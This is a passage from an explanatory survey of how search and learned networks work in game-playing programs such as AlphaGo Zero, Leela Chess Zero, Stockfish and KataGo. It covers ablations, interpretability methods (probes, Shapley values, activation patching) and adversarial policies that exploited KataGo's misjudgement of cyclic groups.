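Removing the search lowered the program's rating by 2,130 points. The rating formula predicts that the network alone would score about one point in every 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check this by playing the games, and the estimate depends on results against a chain of intermediate opponents. Silver and colleagues also warn that ratings are unrealistically high when programs play only related programs, which is why the researchers included AlphaGo's matches against people. The gap is clearly enormous, but its exact size is uncertain.

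Still, the network alone was only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, a program that did search, so we would expect it to score about 37 percent against that program. The network could therefore play Go very well with one forward pass per move, and adding search raised its play to a level no person has reached.

The same researchers also kept the search the same and changed the network. They trained four networks on the same set of games. A residual design, in which each block adds its result to what came before, gained more than 600 Elo over the older design. Putting the policy and value outputs into one network gained about 600 more, partly because it made computation faster. A better network design can therefore improve a program's judgement and also let it search more in five seconds.

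### How the network learns from the search

The network that scored 3,055 played without search, but it had learned from search. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. The training loop works like this:

1. The program plays games against itself, with 1,600 rounds of search for each move.
2. For every position, it records π, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
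3. A training program adjusts the weights so that the network's priors p move closer to π and its value v moves closer to z.
4. If the new network wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best one, it takes over and guides the search in the next round of games.

In step 3, the training program reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the priors match the visit shares. The third penalises large weights, where θ is the set of all weights and c is a small constant.

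In the earlier example of a tree search, the network gave move A a prior of 0.60, B a prior of 0.30 and C a prior of 0.02. Suppose the search makes 800 visits, with 200 to A, 592 to B and 8 to C. The new targets are then 0.25, 0.74 and 0.01. If the network learns to match them, the second term falls from about 1.06 to 0.62. In the next similar position, the network will give B a high prior from the start, and the search can use its visits to check B more deeply.

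If the network gave a good move a very low prior, the search might never visit it and the loop would never correct the mistake. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore replaces a quarter of each move's prior in the current position with random noise. The search then occasionally visits a move like C, and if the move turns out to win, the search visits it more and the network learns to give it a higher prior.

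*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later search. AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. If a game takes 200 moves, with about 1,600 rounds of search per move, the run included about 1.6 trillion rounds. The network's weights hold a compressed and imperfect summary of what those rounds found.

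A network trained on human games learned different things from one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the self-taught one to imitate human players. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 percent right against the self-taught network's 49.0 percent. But when both networks played with search, the self-taught one overtook the other within 24 hours of training.

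Leela Chess Zero trains its policy network on visit counts too. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network seemed to find the winning move in its middle layers but then chose another. To test whether the training target was at fault, they ran the self-play search on these puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1 percent of its visits to the winning move. Training on those visit counts would have taught the network the right move, but the positions had most likely never occurred in training, and what the network had learned from other positions led it to choose another move. With enough search during play, the full engine found the winning moves again.

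### Search in training and search in play

Because search has two jobs, researchers can remove it from training, from play or from both. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how its moves change the game. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robot control and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

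| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with only one step of look-ahead in training | 46.7 |
| To compute the training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and in play after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Once the network had learned from it, searching during play usually added little. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-jointed arm upright. But even in Go, a program could learn a reasonably good policy from searches only two moves deep.

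Hamrick and colleagues also kept the same network but replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator of the game. Sokoban has only five actions, so five search steps are enough to try each one and pick the one with the highest value, but this did much worse than following the policy network without search. The likely reason is that the value estimates were unreliable for moves the policy would rarely make. Monte Carlo tree search avoids most of these errors because the policy's priors steer it away from such moves.

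Jones measured how much training computation could replace search during play in the game of Hex. Two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved versions of them during training, and had versions trained on the largest board play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. With ten times as much training computation, a program could reach the same level with about 15 times less search, for example about 10 positions per move instead of 150. This trade-off held down to a tree of one position, where the program relies on the network alone.

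Jones had expected search during play to take far less computation than training, since search has to solve only one position while training has to improve the network across all the positions that could arise. The training computation included a search of 64 positions for every self-play move, so the trade-off is partly between searching during play and having searched during training. It doesn't show that a network could learn the same skill without search.

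*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's measurements that accurately predicted strength at search sizes beyond the range used for the fit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation that Neumann and Gros found between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they calculated that if the relation also held for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. The relation may not hold for those games, which are far more complex. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can evaluate fewer positions in the time available during a game.

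### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a search engine's skill a network could learn from examples. For every position in 10 million Lichess games, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the moving player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The researchers trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest, with 270 million weights, plays by rating every legal move and choosing the one it rates highest, without examining any reply.

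This network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament between their networks and the standard engines:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
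|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

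Search added between 440 and 693 points, depending on the engine and on which network output played alone. So search during play still matters a great deal in chess, as it does in Go. But Leela's value network alone came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network made up for almost all of the missing search. Even alone, a value network looks one move ahead, because it can choose a move only by rating the position after each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues also caution that the engines differed in training and in the information they received.

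The researchers' own network trailed its teacher by 412 rating points, so it would be expected to score about 9 percent against Stockfish. It had two weaknesses that were predictable from the training data without looking inside the network. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. The researchers had also labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no better than a mate in five, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. To remedy this, they had the program play Stockfish's choice when the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed, so its play was not entirely free of search.

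The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. People often resign lost games, whereas programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil the win. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

Other networks have since done better without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, outperform theirs at a similar size and need less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that it describes as playing at grandmaster level using only its policy output. In the study's match, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but this is a weak test of the claim because grandmasters are usually rated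 several hundred points higher.

### Stockfish's learned evaluation

Stockfish instead kept its search and replaced its readable evaluation. Until 2020 it scored positions with hand-written terms, much as Deep Blue had. In August of that year, the developers added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. The network is efficient to update because a move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the first layer's sums for those pieces instead of recalculating them from scratch.

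Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that adding the network gained 92.8 Elo over 60,000 games, with the new version scoring 63 percent against the old one. A second test of 40,000 games with more processing power showed a gain of 89.5. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version examined only half as many positions per second. The network's better evaluation therefore added far more strength than the reduced search took away. But the developers had trained the network on evaluations from searches of millions of positions, so it had also learned from search.

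The gap grew as the networks improved. A copy of the Stockfish wiki on the Lichess forum, *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind. By 2023 Stockfish used it only when one side was far ahead in material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers then deleted it, which removed about a quarter of the code and weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo, according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*.

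Users gained this strength but lost an evaluation they could read and adjust. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* complained that the old version had about a dozen factors that matched human ideas and that a player could turn on or off. The network has thousands of factors, and they have no names. As with Deep Blue, the old terms never fully explained the engine's play, but switching one off directly changed how the program evaluated positions.

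### Dividing the credit

Deleting Stockfish's old evaluation code in 2023 weakened the engine by only 2 Elo because the network evaluated positions by then. Before 2020, the engine had no other way to evaluate them. An ablation can't show how much a part would contribute in another system, or how much it contributed to training the parts that remain.

The search and the network also depend on each other during play. AlphaGo Zero's search would play very badly without the network, because it would have no priors to guide it and no way to rate an unfinished game. Removing the search lowers the program's rating by about 2,130 Elo points. Adding these two losses would count much of the same strength twice.

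Suppose a program has a rating of 0 with neither part, 1,000 with only the network, 100 with only the search, and 3,000 with both. The search appears to be worth 100 points if it is added first and 2,000 if it is added last. Averaging the two orders credits the search with 1,050 points and the network with 1,950, which add up to 3,000. This is a fair way to share out credit, but it doesn't show that most of the strength comes from combining the two.

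Contributions sometimes nearly add up. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, search raised the median score by 21.8 points when used for training targets, by 20.0 when used to choose training moves, and by 43.6 when used for both. But these are medians over very different tasks, and in two of the games the program did best when it used search only to choose its training moves.

The measured gap also depends on how much time the search gets and which of the network's outputs replaces the search. A policy network trained to suggest several moves for a search to check is being used for a different task when it must choose one move by itself. Researchers face similar problems when they measure how much the software around a language model adds to its abilities.

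Even a perfect measurement of how much search contributes during play would leave out the search used in training, which shaped the network's weights. Researchers would have to train a new network without search to remove that contribution too, and the new network would probably make different judgements from the one they wanted to explain.

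## What can be found inside a learned evaluation

Measuring how much strength a network adds doesn't explain why it rates one position above another. One way to look for reasons is to check whether the network's activations contain ideas that chess players already use, such as king safety. If they do, the network's rating of a position may summarise things that a player could name.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

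In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for recognisable concepts in AlphaZero's network. Researchers had already found such concepts in networks that learned from human text or human-labelled photographs, but those networks could have picked them up from people. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself.

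In this study, a concept is any rule that turns a position into a number. It can be as simple as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the more complex concepts came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, covering such things as forks, pins and pawn structure. They then tested each concept in four steps:

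1. They took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated the concept's value in each, and recorded AlphaZero's activations. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board.
2. For one block, they fitted a probe to up to 100,000 positions.
3. They measured how well the probe predicted the concept in positions it had not seen, 30,000 of them for the numerical concepts.
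4. They repeated this for every block and for many versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

For concepts with a range of values, the probe is a weighted sum w·z + b of the activations z, with the weights chosen to minimise

(1/N) Σ_n (w·z_n + b − c_n)² + λ(Σ_i |w_i| + |b|)

Here c_n is the concept's value in position n. The first term measures the probe's errors, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to construct the concept by combining thousands of activations. The score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. At an r² of 0.75, the typical error is half what it would be if the probe always predicted the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 90 percent correct scores 0.8.

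Probes could predict many concepts well. Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards. Whether the opponent was threatening checkmate became easier to predict all the way through the network, which suggests that a single forward pass takes some account of the opponent's next move. In well-trained networks, threats and differences in material were easiest to predict from an early block and much harder to predict from later ones, so examining only the last block would have missed them. The later blocks may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

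Some concepts were hard to predict anywhere, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Many of these concepts involve pawns, and information about pawns is usually spread over more squares than information about other pieces. The probe can use only a few activations, so a low score may reflect its limits and doesn't show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that there is no threshold at which a concept counts as definitely present.

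The probe's largest errors were more informative, because they reflected a real difference between the two programs. The researchers looked at the few positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the capture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for it.

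### The order in which AlphaZero learned

To see which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues reversed the procedure and predicted the network's value from the concepts. They used tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of concept values, w holds their weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, and space came later and never had much weight. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values beginners learn.

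Before seeing these results, Kramnik examined 100 games between each pair of successive versions and reached similar conclusions. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the version at 64,000 steps was stronger in all respects, but most clearly in king safety. His agreement with the measurements is reassuring, since he could have noticed quite different things.

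AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down, whereas nearly all the earliest recorded human games begin with the king's pawn, and later players tried more alternatives. Separate training runs ended with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening position, two runs gave about 90 percent probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence, and two others gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Chess theorists consider both moves sound. The researchers probed two runs for concepts and found that these had developed very consistently across both, so knowing a network's concepts may not be enough to predict which good move it will prefer.

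### From presence to use

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and explain why causation is hard to test in chess. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, an experimenter can't remove the chance to capture the queen by moving it away without also putting the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but may produce a combination of values that the rest of the network has never processed.

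*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used probes and behavioural tests to study AlphaZero-style programs for Hex. In Hex, two stones form a "bridge" if they share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can still connect the stones through the other. A probe can measure whether the network's activations contain the bridge, while a behavioural test has the opponent take one cell and checks whether the program responds by taking the other. The researchers found that the search discovered concepts before the network encoded them, which fits the fact that the network learns from search results during training. Concepts for short-term play near the end of a game were clearest in the last layers, while concepts for long-term planning were clearest in the middle layers.

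Even when a program passes both tests, the information the probe found may not have caused the behaviour. To learn what an evaluation depends on, researchers therefore often vary the input and record how the evaluation changes.

### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

Chess teachers sometimes ask a student to imagine a position without one of its pieces. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) turns this exercise into a calculation. SHAP is a widely used method based on Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses the same averaging over different orders that can divide a program's strength between search and network.

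For a position with n pieces besides the kings, the credit for piece i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the pieces other than i, and f is the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning with only the pieces in a given set and the kings on the board. The first bracket is the weight of S, chosen so that every order of adding the pieces counts equally. The second is the change in f when piece i is added to S.

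In Spinnato's simplest example, White has rooks on e4 and e3, Black has a queen on c6, and the chances are even. There are four possible sets of rooks that the queen can join:

| Rooks on the board | White's chance without the queen | With the queen | Change in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.0% | 1.7% | −48.3 | 1/3 |
| e4 only | 98.3% | 27.7% | −70.6 | 1/6 |
| e3 only | 98.0% | 28.3% | −69.7 | 1/6 |
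| Both | 99.7% | 50.0% | −49.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is −56 points. The same calculation gives each rook +28. With only the kings on the board, the game is a draw, which counts as 50 percent. Adding the three values to that gives 50 + 28 + 28 − 56 = 50.

These figures are easy to misread as the effect of removing a piece. Taking the queen off the actual board would raise White's chances by 49.7 points, not 56, because the Shapley value also averages over boards with missing rooks. In a position with more pieces, most of the boards in the average could never arise from the game. The method also gives no credit to the kings, because an engine can't evaluate a board without them, even though the best move in one of Spinnato's examples is a king move. With 14 pieces there are already 16,384 sets to evaluate, which takes about five minutes on a laptop.

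Still, the results can be useful to a player. In one lost position, a white pawn gets credit for helping Black because it blocks checkmates that White would otherwise have in several of the reduced positions. But the credit reflects the engine as a whole, both the network's judgement and what the search found, because Stockfish searched each altered board for a tenth of a second.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) had applied Shapley values to concepts instead of pieces in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. As Spinnato describes it, they divided Stockfish's evaluation among features such as material, passed pawns and king safety, and compared the old hand-written evaluation with the neural network that replaced it. They also probed the network. How easily a probe could read a concept correlated only moderately with how important the concept was to the evaluation,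 so ranking concepts by probe accuracy is a poor guide to what the evaluation depends on. The importance scores are imperfect too, because chess concepts overlap. A passed pawn near promotion is also a threat, and how much credit each concept gets depends partly on which others are on the list.

### Concepts that human players lack

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method without this restriction. They broke the activations of each block into 36 recurring patterns, or 720 in all, and displayed them on the board. A few were easy to interpret. One appeared to count how many enemy pieces could reach each square. Another traced diagonal moves, but only up to three squares in the first block, because each layer combines information only from adjacent squares. Most patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained.

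In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went further and looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't use. In a given position, AlphaZero's search ranks one line of play above others, and its network has activations for every position along these lines. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that was consistently stronger along the top-ranked line than along the lower-ranked ones. They kept the direction sparse, so that it relied on as few activations as possible. Each direction they found was an unnamed candidate concept.

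Many candidates could be accidents of one position, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they tested whether another program could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves, trained it on positions where the direction was strong, and checked whether it found the full network's moves in new positions of the same kind. Second, they tested for novelty by comparing how well they could reconstruct the direction from activations recorded on AlphaZero's own games and from activations recorded on games between strong human players. If AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, the direction probably stood for something less common in human play.

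Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts from puzzles. They first solved positions in which a concept was strong, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen by chance one time in 16. There was also no untaught group to show how much the players would have improved from practice alone. They may have learned something more general than the concept, for example that the answer to these puzzles is often a move they would normally dismiss. And because they learned from examples, they could have absorbed the concept without being able to state it, as they do with most chess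 patterns. A larger study would be hard to arrange, since few people play well enough to take part.

The concepts may also depend on familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. It reports that Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Because the pieces move the same way in both games, much of what that network learned must depend on patterns that standard openings produce. AlphaZero may have the same weakness, but this result doesn't show that it does.

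### Explaining a particular move

Later research has tried to connect concepts more closely to moves. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which moves each layer of a Leela network would choose, then calculated how much those moves would change each Stockfish 8 concept on average. If one layer favours moves that improve mobility and a later one favours moves that protect the king, this measure will show the shift. But a move that wins a piece may improve mobility as a side effect, so the measure still doesn't show why the layer favours the move.

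Removing part of a network gives more direct evidence. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an ablation experiment by Litman on Maia-3, a network with five million weights. The experiment showed that one small component had a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves. The finding covers only that component, but it connects an identifiable part of the network to a difference in play.

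*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* starts from the activations of Leela's BT4 network instead of a list of human concepts. It breaks the activations into many separate features and looks at the squares where each is strongest. The researchers then write a rule for what a feature seems to detect and test it on many positions. To catch labels that merely sound right, they check both how often the rule holds when the feature is active and how often the feature is active when the rule holds. Three chess players also rated how consistent and how complex the features were.

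Naming the concepts in a position does not necessarily explain a move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested an earlier system that runs 21 concept probes on a Leela network and gives the five highest-ranked concepts to a language model, which writes the commentary. To score the commentary, the researchers had Anthropic's model Fable 5 translate it into short programs that return true or false for a position, then measured how well the explanation generalised. The probe-based commentary scored 0.051, barely above the baseline's 0.031. The study's own method, which searches for such programs directly, scored 0.296.

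For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov, the probe-based commentary identified a centralised knight, a feature of a great many moves. The program found by the new method combined material, king safety and attacking pressure, and generalised much better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older system, which produces prose for people and scores zero if that prose doesn't translate into a working program. But the example shows that a list of concepts may be accurate without identifying what made the move good.

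### The cyclic groups that Go programs misjudged

A good explanation should also reveal where a system will fail. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. Judging whether a group will survive is one of the most basic skills in the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While choosing a move, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this, the program learned to induce KataGo to build a large ring of connected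 stones, usually around a small enemy group, and then captured the whole ring.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of any human. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

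For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and it often corrected this estimate only one move before losing the ring. A complete record of its search would not have explained the mistake, because the search worked properly but relied on bad evaluations. More search helped somewhat, since some lines reached the capture, but the network misjudged too many positions for search to remove the errors.

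Wang and colleagues found this fault by attacking KataGo's behaviour, and examined its activations only afterwards. The program had been public since 2019 and many players used it to analyse their games, yet as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weakness before. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Retraining KataGo on such positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but it doesn't explain what those channels calculate or why they go wrong on rings.

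### Attempts to explain and repair the fault

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, it may pass partial counts from stone to stone and add them up. This works in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way round and include the same liberties more than once, so a group that is about to be captured appears to have plenty. Wu found that breaking the ring usually corrected the evaluation, even when the enemy group inside was still surrounded. He thought large rings of this kind mattered in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training would have done little to produce a better method.

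In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the convolution part of this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a design in which information does not have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. With 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of the best humans or better, but it still lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker that used rings. It misjudged rings even on a small 11×11 board. The fault therefore doesn't require convolution, although convolution may contribute to it in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never encounter positions that would expose a shared mistake. That agrees with Wu's point about rare positions, but it explains why training didn't correct the error, not what the network computes.

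Retraining helped only against attacks that the program had already met. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings, and later increased the share. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Researchers then trained new attackers against each improved version:

| Defender | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
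| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, not retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the most thorough attempt, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defence, won 42 percent of its games against it. The attacks still used rings, with different sizes, positions and stones inside. A person who has learned to watch for a ring finds these variations about equally easy to handle. Despite thousands of examples, KataGo apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not the general idea.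 The training did make KataGo safer, since attackers won less often against the retrained versions than against the original, and their attacks took more computation to find.

Another attacker, trained against the December 2023 version, found a fault unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevented it from taking one back. KataGo's input includes information about which moves that rule forbids. A probe would therefore have found the information easily, even though the program failed to use it in this situation.

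### How concept-based accounts do on the four tests

Concept-based accounts only partly pass the first test, which is to describe the steps. They can show that information about a threat appears by a certain block and fades later, but they rarely show how the network calculates it. One of the few exceptions is the calculation of diagonal moves, which extends a few squares further in each block.

Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation without running the network is harder than the probe scores suggest. An r² above 0.75 means that a probe can predict Stockfish's score, not AlphaZero's own evaluation, from AlphaZero's activations, and getting those activations requires running the network. Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from the concepts alone would avoid that step, and the sensible piece values suggest that this works roughly. But small differences in evaluation often decide chess games, and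 a rough prediction will miss them.

Concept-based accounts did not predict the failure with rings, and a better probe might not have either. A probe for liberties that was wrong only in positions with large rings would still have an almost perfect average score on normal games, so someone would have had to think of testing rings separately. Once someone suspects a particular weakness, comparing activations can help locate it, as it did in layer 26.

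For the fourth test, the old Stockfish offers a rough comparison. Its programmers tried to build chess judgement by hand from the same concepts that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes, and the resulting evaluation was much weaker than the network that replaced it. They weren't trying to copy a network, and a better combination of concepts might have closed some of the gap. Schut and colleagues passed some of AlphaZero's judgement to a weaker version of itself by selecting positions in which a concept was strong. But the weaker network learned from AlphaZero's moves in those positions, so the full network was still needed to supply the answers.

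## Search that a network has learned for itself

Leela's policy network can find a knight sacrifice that works only because checkmate follows on the next move. It does this in one forward pass, with the search code switched off. Training may have taught it to recognise positions where such sacrifices tend to work. Or its layers may contain something like a search that finds the checkmate and then favours the move leading to it.

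Playing strength can't show whether a chess network looks ahead or relies on heuristics, because a large enough set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, could also produce good moves. For example, a network could favour moves that create the recognisable shape of a knight fork without computing anything about what happens next. A network that looks ahead uses information about future moves to choose the present one. To demonstrate look-ahead, researchers have to find information about a future move in the network's activations and then show that disturbing this information changes the present choice.

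Search requires more than look-ahead, since a network could look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with any other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. Any search inside Leela's network would also have to be short. The network has 15 layers, so it can't go through hundreds of successive rounds as the search code does, although each layer processes all 64 squares at once.

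### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board, as a language model does for each token. The score of a move depends only on the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

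They needed positions that were hard to judge by rules of thumb, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. They discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave more than 10 percent probability to one of the player's correct moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent, and in which the weak network predicted the opponent's reply, so that the line was largely forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4, the third move counting both players.

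For each puzzle, the researchers also needed a corrupted position for activation patching. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 percent but hardly reduced the weak network's preference for it. From these, they picked the change that affected the weak network's move probabilities least. The chosen change therefore disrupts something that Leela computes and the weak network doesn't. This could be look-ahead, or it could be recognition of a subtle pattern that only a large network has the capacity to learn.

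In the example of Paris and Rome, patching restored the clean run's answer, but Jenner and colleagues used it to damage a correct one. They ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. For a probability p, the log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to only about 37 percent. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's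 landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's in the late ones. One would expect this order if the network computed the third move and then used it to choose the first.

The attention part of each layer contains 24 heads. Each head computes a table of 64 × 64 weights that control how much information passes from one square to another. When the researchers patched one head at a time, head L12H12 had by far the largest effect. They then set one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, the entry in L12H12's table that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the other 4,095 entries had much less effect. But in most puzzles the entry mattered less, so L12H12 can't be the only route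 by which future moves affect the choice.

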